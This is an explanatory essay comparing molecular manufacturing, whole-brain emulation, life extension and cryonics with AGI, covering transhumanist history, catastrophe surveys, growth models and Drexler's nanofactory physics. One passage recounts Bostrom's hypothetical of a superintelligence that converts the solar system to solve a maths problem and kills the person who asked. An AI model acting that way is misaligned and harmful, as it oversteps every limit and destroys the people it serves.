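# Nanotechnology, whole-brain emulation, biological immortality and cronics compared with AGI as long-run transformations

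## Four technologies and why they are compared with AGI

Writers on the long-term future have often compared artificial general intelligence (AGI) with four other proposed technologies: molecular manufacturing, whole-brain emulation, biological immortality and cryonics. Molecular manufacturing would make things with machines the size of molecules. Whole-brain emulation would run a particular person's brain on a computer. Biological immortality would stop the risk of death from rising with age. Cryonics keeps the dead at low temperature in the hope that somebody can one day revive them. The storage is already possible, but the revival is not, and the other three technologies do not yet exist.

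These technologies are compared with AGI because of the claim that they too could bring about a long-run transformation, meaning a change that alters the course of civilisation for centuries or longer.

### What the terms mean

AGI is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. A program that only plays chess is not an AGI, even if it plays better than any person. A firm could use the same AGI to draft a contract, find a fault in its payroll software and plan next year's product, without rebuilding the system between jobs.

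Superintelligence is any mind, such as an AI or an improved human brain running on a computer, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, quoted in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines, which would then design even better ones. A laboratory with a superintelligence might receive working designs that its human staff could not have produced and would struggle to check.

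Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, means making large products with molecular machines that guide reactive molecules into chosen positions, whereas chemists mostly mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. The engineer Eric Drexler, who did most to develop the idea, imagines a factory that fits on a desktop. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, relays his description of how the factory would take in simple compounds of common elements such as carbon and nitrogen, read a data file and build the object in the file, much as a 3D printer does. In his book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler estimated that making a one-kilogram object would take under 10,000 seconds, or a little less than three hours. Most of what companies now call nanotechnology, such as carbon nanotubes, could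 not build large objects to order.

Whole-brain emulation, which older writers call uploading, is a computer model that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Bostrom's history describes three steps, which are to scan the brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan using models of each type of neuron, and run the result on a powerful computer. In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) imagined the operation from the patient's side. A robot surgeon models the top layer of the brain while the patient lies awake. The patient presses a button that lets the model stand in for the living tissue and feels no difference. The surgeon then removes that layer and moves down to the next. At the end the person wakes in a new body, able to think a thousand times faster, store backups and exist in several copies. Bostrom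 notes that even enthusiasts disagree about whether the person who wakes is the one who lay down.

Biological immortality means that the risk of death no longer rises with age, though accidents and disease can still kill. For example, a woman of 150 might have the same chance of dying in the coming year as she had at 30. If that chance stayed at one in a thousand, half of the people like her would die within about 700 years.

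Cryonics means preserving a legally dead person at low temperature in the hope that later technology can revive them. If a patient dies of cancer, for example, a team cools the body and stores it in liquid nitrogen. Reviving the patient would require curing the cancer and repairing the damage done by dying and by the cold. The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle has sketched the only clinical trial that would show whether cryonics works, which is to preserve some subjects, wait 100 years, and see whether the technology of 2125 can revive them. Unlike the other three technologies, cryonics depends on other technologies being developed later.

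### Where the grouping came from

Cryonics came first. Robert Ettinger, a physics and mathematics teacher from Michigan, privately published a short version of *The Prospect of Immortality* in 1962, and Doubleday published the full book in 1964. The Cryonics Society records that it became a Book of the Month Club selection and appeared in nine languages. Ettinger argued from the fact that sufficient cold preserves a body indefinitely and the assumption that medicine would eventually learn to repair almost any damage, including old age and freezing. *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?*, by the blogger bheater, quotes the passage. The historian Jill Lepore reports in *The Iceman* that credentialled laboratory researchers generally do not expect the dead to be revived. Ettinger's argument also had a gap, because he could not describe the technology that would make the repairs.

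In *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, a talk to a life-extension festival at Lake Tahoe, Drexler (1985) started from the machinery inside living cells, which already builds proteins to coded instructions. He argued that engineers could learn to design such machines and use them to build better ones. A device with its own tiny computer could then enter a cell, find a chemical bond that should not be there and cut it. Machines like that might reverse ageing and make the repairs that Ettinger's cryonics patients needed.

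Drexler also acknowledged a tactical advantage. He told the audience that people resist a direct appeal to avoid death, whereas nanotechnology was "full of hooks that grab people" and led them to life extension indirectly. Bundling the technologies was therefore partly a way of selling cryonics. That does not make the technical links between them false, and Drexler insisted that the engineering had come first, but it is a good reason to examine each link separately. His book *Engines of Creation* followed in 1986, with chapters on thinking machines, healing, long life and weapons. That same year, he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for nanotechnology.

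Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), from which he adapted *After Life*, tied uploading to AI. By comparing the retina with computer-vision programs that did roughly the same work and scaling up to the whole brain, he estimated that matching the brain would take 10 trillion instructions per second. He thought supercomputers would reach that speed in a little over twenty years. He expected machines to surpass human minds eventually, and argued that a long life would lose much of its point if people had to spend it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. Moravec proposed uploading as the remedy, which made it a response to advanced AI rather than a substitute for it.

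These ideas came together in the transhumanist movement, which wants to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Max More and Tom Morrow launched *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. According to Bostrom, the institute's mailing list mattered more than its conferences, and regulars in the circle included the economist Robin Hanson and the future neuroscientist Anders Sandberg. *Extropy* printed Merkle on uploading in 1993 and Hanson's "If Uploads Come First" in 1994. Filiss's *Uploading* lists both as references. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make the subject academically respectable. The movement kept its ties to cryonics, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Publications* list includes a chapter by Bostrom in a 2005 reissue of Ettinger's book.

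Bostrom's early work on catastrophe came out of the same circles. His post *Existential Risks* (2001) announced a paper he had just presented at a Foresight gathering and would soon present again at a transhumanist conference in Berlin. The published version, *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically cut its potential. It then ranked the ways humanity might suddenly end, placing deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind nuclear war and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that gets shut down.

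Bostrom ranked nanotechnology as the top risk because a self-copying robot that eats the biosphere looked easier to build than a defence against it, and because its makers would not need rare isotopes or large factories that inspectors could spot. His example of the danger from superintelligence was a machine that is given a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve it, and kills the person who asked. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion, not as a firm finding.

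### The 2008 survey

Bostrom became founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. In July 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks and asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers, some of which appear below.

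| Cause, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

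Nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI tie for first place as causes of extinction, at five times the figure for nuclear war. They differ lower down. Participants thought nanotechnology weapons more than twice as likely as AI to kill a million people. For AI the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same, which suggests that the typical respondent saw little middle ground: an AI disaster that large would probably finish everyone. (The medians come from separate questions, so the comparison is rough.)

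Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and advised caution about its results. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and this could have raised the medians. The respondents were also people who had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophe. The numbers are therefore poor evidence of the risks themselves, though they are good evidence of what this group believed in 2008. Respondents also disagreed about what to do. Some wanted funders to avoid nanotechnology and AI, while others wanted crash programmes to put both in the right hands.

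The survey had no question on emulation, ageing or cryonics. Of the four technologies, only molecular manufacturing had come to be seen, like AI, as dangerous as well as promising.

### How attention moved to AI

The tie did not last. In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, studied how young fields grow, choosing cases partly because they resembled the small field then studying risks from advanced AI. His report, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, treats cryonics and molecular nanotechnology together as examples of failure. Cryonics organisations had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology had attracted little money, and the US National Nanotechnology Initiative had largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

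Muehlhauser suggests that the cryonics and nanotechnology movements contributed to their own difficulties. They courted the general public before they had done much technical work, which irritated scientists in neighboring fields, and they wrote dismissively about those fields. Cryobiologists and chemists then shut them out. According to a cryonicist, cryobiologists changed their societies' bylaws to block new members and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser is very unsure whether any of this affected the fields' growth. They may have stayed small because scientists doubted that the technologies would work, and his evidence cannot separate the two explanations.

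Whatever the cause, writing on the effects of molecular manufacturing declined. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) found that most of this literature was by then more than ten years old. Meanwhile, machine learning had given AI researchers working systems that improved from year to year, which Drexler's followers lacked.

### Two meanings of "alternative"

People who call these technologies alternatives to AGI may mean one of two things. The first is that the technology could transform the world even if nobody ever built AGI. Bostrom made this kind of claim in his 2005 history, where he wrote that superintelligence, molecular nanotechnology or uploading could each radically change the human condition. Whether such a claim is right depends on whether human researchers could build the technology without AGI, and on how much would change if they did.

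The other meaning concerns rivalry. Several fields advance at once, and each competes with AGI for attention, money and researchers. Comparing them in this sense means asking what an extra dollar or researcher would achieve in each field. Any field can be accused of drawing attention from other work. For example, Umbrello and Baum cite ethicists who objected that talk of molecular manufacturing drew attention away from the nanotechnology already in laboratories.

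A technology can be an alternative to AGI either as another way to transform the world or as a competitor for funds. Molecular manufacturing is a serious candidate for the first but has never competed much for funds. Cryonics is a weak alternative in both senses, because it takes few resources and can't revive anyone until some other technology arrives. An alternative to AGI is also not necessarily independent of AI. Umbrello and Baum, who add up the likely effects of molecular manufacturing sector by sector, count its effect on AI among the harms.

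### Technological maturity

Even a technology that could transform the world without AGI may be an alternative to it only for a while. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. That end state is now called technological maturity. Bostrom reasons that neglecting a technology only delays a capability, because general progress in instruments and understanding makes the neglected route easier until a tiny effort is enough, or researchers reach the same capability another way. Funding decisions would therefore affect only when a capability arrives.

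If that is right, a world with molecular manufacturing but no AGI would be temporary. Both technologies would eventually arrive, and the open questions are which comes first and how long the gap lasts. Bostrom thought the outcome might well depend on the order in which they arrive, as well as on laws, culture, individual choices and luck. He added that having a capability does not commit anyone to using it.

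Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might be able to develop one and never do so. If scientific work stops, the conjecture doesn't apply. It is most persuasive for capabilities that many fields are working toward in different ways, such as the finer control of matter that chemists, biologists and chipmakers all pursue. It is less persuasive for a project that needs decades of expensive work with no other use.

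It also supports cryonics less than it seems to. At most it implies that people will someday be able to repair a preserved body, if such repair is possible at all. It doesn't guarantee that a particular body will still exist by then, or still contain what the repair requires. Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw, according to Bostrom's history.

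## What gives a technology lasting influence

If people will eventually gain almost every possible capability, inventing a technology early mostly changes when it arrives. A technology could still have lasting effects by permanently raising the growth rate, so that knowledge and wealth increase faster in every later decade. It could also make a state of affairs permanent (lock-in), for example by letting a government keep power for thousands of years. Or it could cause or prevent a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover.

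Faster growth matters partly because it affects lock-in and catastrophe. Matter and energy are limited, so a civilisation that grows faster may only reach the same ceiling sooner, but it has less time to make decisions on the way. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, believed that the US government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had needed to decide within 24 hours. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which quotes him, argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

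### Electricity, nuclear weapons and the pill

Electricity changed daily life about as much as any invention has, yet the economic growth rate barely moved. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) reports that income per person in the United States has risen by around 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that includes years before the first power stations and the decades when firms wired up factories and homes. Electricity probably helped to sustain that rate, since growth might have slowed without it, but did not raise it to 3 percent. Electricity also made computers possible, so any lasting effect of AGI or emulation would be partly an effect of electricity. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) treats AI as the latest general purpose technology in the same family as electricity, though he thinks automating intelligence arguably has broader effects.

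Nuclear weapons matter because a nuclear war could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, though respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey thought extinction unlikely. If no such war happens, the weapons may leave few traces in a thousand years. They may also have deterred a third world war.

It is harder to say whether the contraceptive pill will have a lasting influence. It went on sale in the United States in 1960, but birth rates in rich countries had been falling since about 1880, according to Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. The pill can't have started the decline, though it may have deepened it. Women in high-income countries had about 1.7 children each in the late 2010s, and a population needs about 2.1 to stay level. The pill doesn't make low birth rates permanent, since people can decide to have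 more children. Whether it has a lasting effect on growth depends on how the number of people affects the number of new ideas.

### The research equation

Economists often describe the production of ideas with one equation:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

- A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology.
- dA/dt is the speed at which that stock rises.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive research is in general.
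- λ (lambda) measures duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is below 1, some of them repeat each other's work.
- φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, they help. If it is negative, the easy discoveries have gone and the next ones are harder.

Jones uses the same equation with slightly different letters. Assuming λ is 1, he finds that data for the whole US economy fit a φ of about −2. Dividing both sides by A then gives a growth rate of δL/A³, where A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. Each time the level of technology doubles, keeping the same percentage growth rate takes eight times as many researchers.

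Suppose technology is growing by 1 percent a year and the number of researchers suddenly doubles. Growth jumps to 2 percent. But the extra discoveries use up the easier problems, and Jones calculates that half of the extra growth is gone after about 14 years. Growth eventually returns to 1 percent, with technology 26 percent more advanced than it would have been (the cube root of 2 is 1.26). Larger increases work the same way. Jones estimates that three times as many researchers would eventually make incomes 1.44 times as high, and seven times as many would make them 1.91 times as high.

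In this model, technology keeps growing only if the number of researchers keeps growing. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, along with the population, incomes rise by about 0.3 percent a year in the long run. Incomes have actually grown by 2 percent a year, mostly because of changes that cannot continue forever, such as more years of schooling and a larger share of workers in research. If the number of researchers instead fell by 1 percent a year, technology in the model would never rise more than about 59 percent above its present level.

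The contraceptive pill would be important if it caused a permanent fall in population, because fewer people could mean fewer researchers. But fewer than 10 million people worldwide work as full-time researchers, so their number could rise for a long time while the population shrinks. The pill may also have added researchers by helping women plan careers. Women made up less than 3 percent of US inventors in 1976 and still less than 12 percent in 2016.

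The value of φ matters a great deal and varies by field. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, although by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Relative to the progress made, research productivity fell much less for chips than in the economy as a whole. With Jones's figure for chips, doubling the number of researchers would eventually multiply transistor density by 32, and the faster growth could last a century or more.

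### Workers that output can buy

So far, L has changed for reasons outside the equation. The result is very different if people can turn output into more workers. Suppose a machine can do any job a person can, and costs as much as one worker produces in two years. If society spends a fifth of its output on such machines, the workforce grows by 10 percent a year. Once better technology has doubled what each worker produces, the same fifth buys twice as many machines, and the workforce grows by 20 percent a year. More workers make more discoveries, which raise output again. Discoveries still get harder, but the number of researchers grows ever faster, and Davidson finds that with realistic values this makes growth accelerate.

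He argues that something like this has already happened. For most of history, more output meant more food, which meant more people, who had more ideas. Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, and only a few hundred more to reach 3 percent. From about 1880, richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth stopped accelerating.

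The evidence for this account is suggestive. Davidson cites a comparison of five regions isolated from one another, whose ranking by population in 10,000 BC matched their ranking by level of technology in 1500. But he admits that Eurasia may have started with better plants and animals to domesticate. A model built on the feedback between people and ideas also fails to predict how quickly growth rose around the Industrial Revolution.

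Davidson defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year, which would double it in under three years. He put the chance of this happening by 2100 at more than 10 percent. He based this on a more than 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and a more than one in three chance that it then causes explosive growth. In a survey he cites, economists gave a 90 percent chance that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year, but nobody had asked them to consider advanced AI. His estimate for the arrival of AI was a lower bound and predates most of the recent progress.

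### Growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, interprets the same history as a few long periods of steady growth separated by jumps. In his simplest model, world output doubled every 230,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 860 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. If another jump resembled an earlier one, output might then double every few years or faster, with estimates ranging from under three weeks to four years. The version he prefers, which allows old and new modes of growth to complement or replace each other, gives a doubling time of about one to two weeks.

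These numbers look more precise than they are. Hanson had only a handful of past modes to work with, and his figures for prehistoric output depend on rough guesses about population. His preferred model also suggested that the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, but it didn't arrive in either year. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that continuous acceleration could explain the same record. The history is a good reason not to assume that 2 or 3 percent growth is the limit, but it is poor evidence about when growth might speed up again, and it doesn't identify the technology that would cause it.

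### The five technologies

The table applies the research equation to each technology, with λ at 1 and φ at −2. The inputs are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Technology | Assumed change | Long-run result for technology in general |
|---|---|---|
| Cryonics | 250 revived patients join 10 million researchers | Less than 0.001% higher |
| Biological immortality | Working lives double, so L doubles once | 26% higher |
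| Molecular manufacturing | Cheaper instruments double δ once | 26% higher |
| Whole-brain emulation | L doubles every year | Grows 26% a year while the doubling lasts |
| AGI | L doubles every year | Grows 26% a year while the doubling lasts, or faster if each worker also improves |

Cryonics would barely change L even if every patient preserved by 2017 came back and took up research. Its importance is to the patients.

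Ending ageing would do more, but slowly. If researchers worked for 80 years instead of 40, their number would take four decades to double. If nobody ever retired and the same number of recruits joined each year, the number of researchers would keep rising, but by a shrinking percentage. Longer lives would also allow more training. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, 20 extra years would multiply output per researcher by about 2.7, but this gain, too, would come only once. Ageing research is therefore unlikely to raise the growth rate permanently, and a claim that it would shape the far future has to rest mainly on lock-in, for example through rulers who never die.

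Emulations and AGI both make L copyable. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, while a copy of a program needs only a computer and power. Davidson names whole-brain emulation as another technology that could restore the old link between output and population, and Hanson's "If Uploads Come First" starts from the same possibility. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in efficiency, which let the same chips run more AI researchers, to population growth. But if the number of AI researchers stopped rising, progress would slow just as it does with a fixed number of people.

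Molecular manufacturing is the hardest case. It would make machines and materials cheap, but somebody would still have to design the products. Davidson compares this to handing out more and more laptops, which stops helping once there is nobody left to use the extra ones. However, Trammell and Korinek, in a review of economic models of AI, conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did the research. A desktop factory that can build another factory would not be enough for full automation, which also has to cover transport, repairs, sales and care. Without AGI or emulations, the stronger argument that molecular manufacturing matters for the far future is the danger of the weapons it could produce.

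### The slowest tasks

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones raised the best-known objection to explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their conclusion that AI could in principle replace people in producing ideas, but that growth would still be limited by the parts of the economy that are hardest to improve. Suppose a new drug takes four years to design and six years to test. If AI cuts the design time to nothing, the drug still takes six years instead of ten, which is less than twice as fast.

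Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. They suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy. Total output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Their preferred value is 0.3, which means not easily. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, and infinitely productive software would raise output by 2 percent at most unless σ were above 0.5. Doing the same for all intellectual work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by 18 percent. If free manufacturing covered a tenth of the economy, the formula would give about 5 percent. These are one-off gains for a fixed set of tasks, and they leave out any new products.

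Jones and Tonetti also let automation spread over time in both research and production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its history of automation rests on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic" measurement, which they made by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when.

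Davidson replied in 2021 that people might eventually automate every essential task or reorganise work to avoid the ones they can't, and that even partial automation could speed up growth for a while. He conceded that some tasks, such as care work, may stay with humans because customers want a human. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research fields, where advances in each field help the others and higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, automating all software research and only 5 percent of other research makes growth infinite within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough.

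*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, separately objects that such results are very sensitive to the returns to adding more machines. If those returns are slightly too low, growth eventually fades, and if they are slightly higher, output goes to infinity. This is a fair reason to distrust any exact date, but a weaker reason to expect another century of steady 2 percent growth because, as Davidson points out, most models produce steady growth only when one parameter has exactly the right value.

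Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do every task, and Jones accepts that it would accelerate once they could do the vast majority. The two sides still disagree about how long that would take and whether some essential task will always need a person. AGI and emulations could take over nearly all intellectual work, including the design of better robots. Physical work would remain the bottleneck until there were enough of those robots, and a six-year drug trial might still take six years.

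## Molecular manufacturing: how it would work and what it would allow

Even if machines took over most intellectual work, physical production could still hold the economy back. Molecular manufacturing is a proposal to speed up production with desktop factories that could also make more factories. Nobody has built one, and scientists disagree about whether anyone can.

### What it is not

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative's definition of nanotechnology covers almost any control of matter at about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Open Philanthropy does not count carbon nanotubes and other nanomaterials as molecular manufacturing, because they cannot build large objects to order.

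Chipmakers build to a specified design by using light to print a pattern on silicon and then etching it. This shapes billions of features at once but does not control where each atom goes. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) puts the metal lines on that year's advanced chips about 24 nanometres apart, or roughly 150 times the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

Ordinary chemistry is already precise to the atom, since every aspirin molecule has the same atoms in the same arrangement. But chemists rely on random collisions between molecules, so they usually can't make one spot on a surface react without identical spots beside it reacting too. A machine could do this by carrying a reactive molecule to the chosen spot.

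In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler explains that such a machine would hold a reactive molecule and control how it meets another. Ordinary chemical forces would then form the bond. He rejects the idea, common in popular accounts, that the machine would pick up single atoms with tiny fingers, and says this image caused a "pointless, toxic controversy". His own early writing may have contributed to the controversy. *Engines of Creation* described machines that would bond atoms together in almost any stable pattern, and used the phrase "universal assembler" in a heading, though it also said that assemblers could not build everything.

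### Making one bond

Drexler first worked out the physics in *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), his MIT doctoral thesis, supervised by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. He expanded it into *Nanosystems*, which first covers thermal motion, errors and energy loss, then presents designs for bearings, gears, computers and finally a factory.

The factory would take in a solution of small organic molecules. A sorting mechanism would let only the right kind through and turn them all to face the same way. Other machinery would load each molecule onto a tool, which Drexler compares to a stapler that holds a single staple. The tool would have a handle for a robot arm to grip and a few reactive atoms at its tip.

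The arm presses the tip against a chosen site on the workpiece. A bond forms, and when the arm pulls back, the atoms stay behind. The arm can also push hard enough to drive a reaction that would not happen by itself. The used tool then travels back through a tube inside the arm, and a fresh one takes its place. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Drexler's estimate that one arm would do this about a million times a second. The work would take place in a vacuum, because a stray molecule could react with the tip and spoil it.

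### Thermal motion

At room temperature everything jiggles, so the tip might miss its target. Drexler's analysis treats the arm as a spring. Heat knocks the tip sideways and the arm's stiffness pulls it back. The typical error is given by

σ² = kT/k_s

- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the tip's position in one direction.
- k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
- T is the temperature, about 300 kelvin in a warm room.
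- k_s is the stiffness, meaning the force needed to push the tip aside by a given distance.

At room temperature, kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ² is 4 × 10⁻²² square metres, so the standard deviation σ is 0.02 nanometres. A carbon-carbon bond is 0.154 nanometres long. The tip would have to stray by more than seven standard deviations to miss by a full bond length, which would happen less than once in ten trillion attempts.

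An arm with a tenth of that stiffness would have a σ of about 0.064 nanometres, and would miss by a bond length about once in 60 attempts. That is why Drexler designed a short, thick arm and favoured diamond-like materials. The formula covers only the tip's position, and the chemistry determines whether the right bond forms when the tip arrives.

Drexler's popular account gives an error rate of one in a trillion. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives one in a thousand trillion for an arm choosing between the two ends of a carbon-carbon double bond. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation placed one atom, about 50 billion would be misplaced even at the lower rate. Drexler's claim that a large product might have "just a few atoms out of place" is far too optimistic for a one-kilogram product.

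Spare parts can make up for many of these errors. Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, proposes grouping eight devices with one spare, so that a group fails only if two or more of its nine devices fail. If each device has a 1 percent chance of failing, the group has about a 0.3 percent chance. Combining eight of these groups with one spare group reduces the chance of failure to about 0.04 percent.

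### Why small machines are fast

Small machines can repeat a motion more often than large ones moving at the same speed, because their parts travel shorter distances. At 2 metres per second, a tool tip could move 100 nanometres out and back 10 million times a second. A robot arm reaching out a metre at that speed would make one round trip a second.

In a 2003 debate quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler said that parts a million times smaller work a million times as often, and that a factory's output per kilogram of machinery rises by the same factor. This assumes that smaller machines handle proportionally smaller pieces. The gain is much larger for the tools Phoenix considers, which place single atoms whatever their size. If one of these tools is a tenth as long as another, it works ten times as often and weighs a thousandth as much, so it can process its own weight 10,000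 times as fast.

Phoenix's example is a scanning probe microscope, which can move atoms with a very sharp needle. If the microscope weighed two kilograms and placed ten carbon atoms a second, it would need about 10²⁵ seconds to place its own weight, over 20 million times the age of the universe. A tool a million times shorter would need about ten seconds. (Phoenix's own figures are ten times longer, apparently because he forgot to divide by the ten atoms a second.)

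MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes an arm 100 nanometres long, and *Nanomedicine* counts about 4 million atoms in Drexler's design for such an arm, or 8 million with its supports. At a million atoms a second, the arm could place as many atoms as it and its supports contain in eight seconds, while an inkjet printer takes nearly three hours to print its own weight in ink.

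One arm would still make very little. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* points out that a device placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make a gram. Making a kilogram in an hour would take about 14 million billion arms working at that speed, but at the weight *Nanomedicine* gives for each arm, they would weigh only about two grams in total.

### The factory

Those arms would make tiny parts. Drexler proposes combining them through convergent assembly, in which small machines join parts into blocks, larger machines join those blocks into bigger ones, and so on. He says that if every piece of a car consisted of a thousand smaller pieces, only ten levels of assembly would separate the car from its molecules.

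The design in *Nanosystems* also has ten stages. The early stages use mills, in which belts and rollers repeat one operation very quickly to make standard blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre across. Programmable arms then assemble the blocks, and each later stage uses larger and slower machines. Freitas and Merkle report that the factory would weigh about a kilogram and take around an hour to make an object of the same weight, about 20 centimetres across. Rintamaki adds that the factory would give off 1.1 kilowatts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater.

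Rintamaki thinks much of the book's mathematics holds up but is unsure about the factory, partly because later studies of molecular computers found more kinds of friction than Drexler counted. If the motors, gears and sensors each lost more energy than Drexler assumed, the losses would add up across the factory.

Even a factory much worse than Drexler's could be remarkable. Phoenix describes a deliberately crude design that might build a factory twice its own size in less than a day. If Drexler's factory copied itself every hour, one machine would become about 17 million in a day. They would give off around 18 gigawatts of heat, and the need for cooling and raw materials would soon limit the doubling.

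### Goods, computers and medicine

Freitas (2006) imagines a factory in almost every home in developed countries, making consumer goods from piped acetylene or propane. The raw materials would be cheap, and the same machine could make many products. Drexler expects lighter materials to cut the mass and cost of spacecraft by a factor of ten or more.

Umbrello and Baum think the largest benefits would be environmental. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air already exist, but they are expensive to run. Making enough of them to matter would take an industry about the size of carmaking or somewhat smaller, and running them would take about 1 percent of the world's energy. Molecular manufacturing might provide both the machines and cheap solar panels to power them.

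They expect only modest benefits from cheaper goods in general. An extra coat matters less to someone who already has five, and people who lost their jobs to the factories might end up poorer. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Robin Hanson accepts that physics allows vastly better manufacturing but criticises Drexler's economic and social reasoning as improvised. Drexler himself now thinks that advances in robotics and automated research would have broadly similar effects, which makes molecular manufacturing less important than it might seem.

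The argument that molecular manufacturing would allow better computers is more specific. *Nanosystems* describes logic gates made of sliding rods, and Rintamaki compares them with the electronic gates of 2024.

| | Drexler's mechanical gate | Electronic gate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 10⁻²⁶ cubic metres | About 1.4 × 10⁻²³ cubic metres |
| Switching time | About 100 picoseconds | A few picoseconds |
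| Energy per switch | Under 10⁻²¹ joules | About 10⁻¹⁸ joules |

The mechanical gate is slower but takes up about a thousandth of the space and uses less than a thousandth of the energy. Drexler estimated that a computer built from such gates could carry out 10¹⁶ instructions a second per watt. If that estimate and Moravec's figure of 10¹³ instructions a second for a human brain were both right, one watt could run a thousand brains' worth of computation.

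Both numbers are doubtful. Rintamaki couldn't find the full calculation behind Drexler's, and the extra friction would be another reason to doubt it. But even a much smaller improvement would make computing far cheaper, and so make AGI and whole-brain emulation cheaper to run. The factory could also make electronic chips, which Drexler left out of his analysis because quantum effects make them harder to model.

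In medicine, machines much smaller than a cell could deliver a treatment to one diseased cell and leave its neighbours alone. More ambitious versions would repair the damage of ageing or the injuries of frozen patients. A factory would supply the machines, but doctors would still have to learn which molecules to change and test whether changing them was safe.

### Weapons and arms races

Molecular manufacturing could be used to make weapons, since it could make almost any machine. *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) records Drexler's view that the technology would allow new and powerful weapons. Open Philanthropy expects it to make weapons easier to develop and cheaper to mass-produce, with only a tiny industrial base.

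Today a country that wants thousands more missiles needs large plants and several years, which gives its rivals time to notice and respond. If factories could copy themselves in a day, a country with a lead of a few weeks might build an overwhelming arsenal before anyone else had started. Its rivals would know this, so each side would have reason to rush, and perhaps to attack first.

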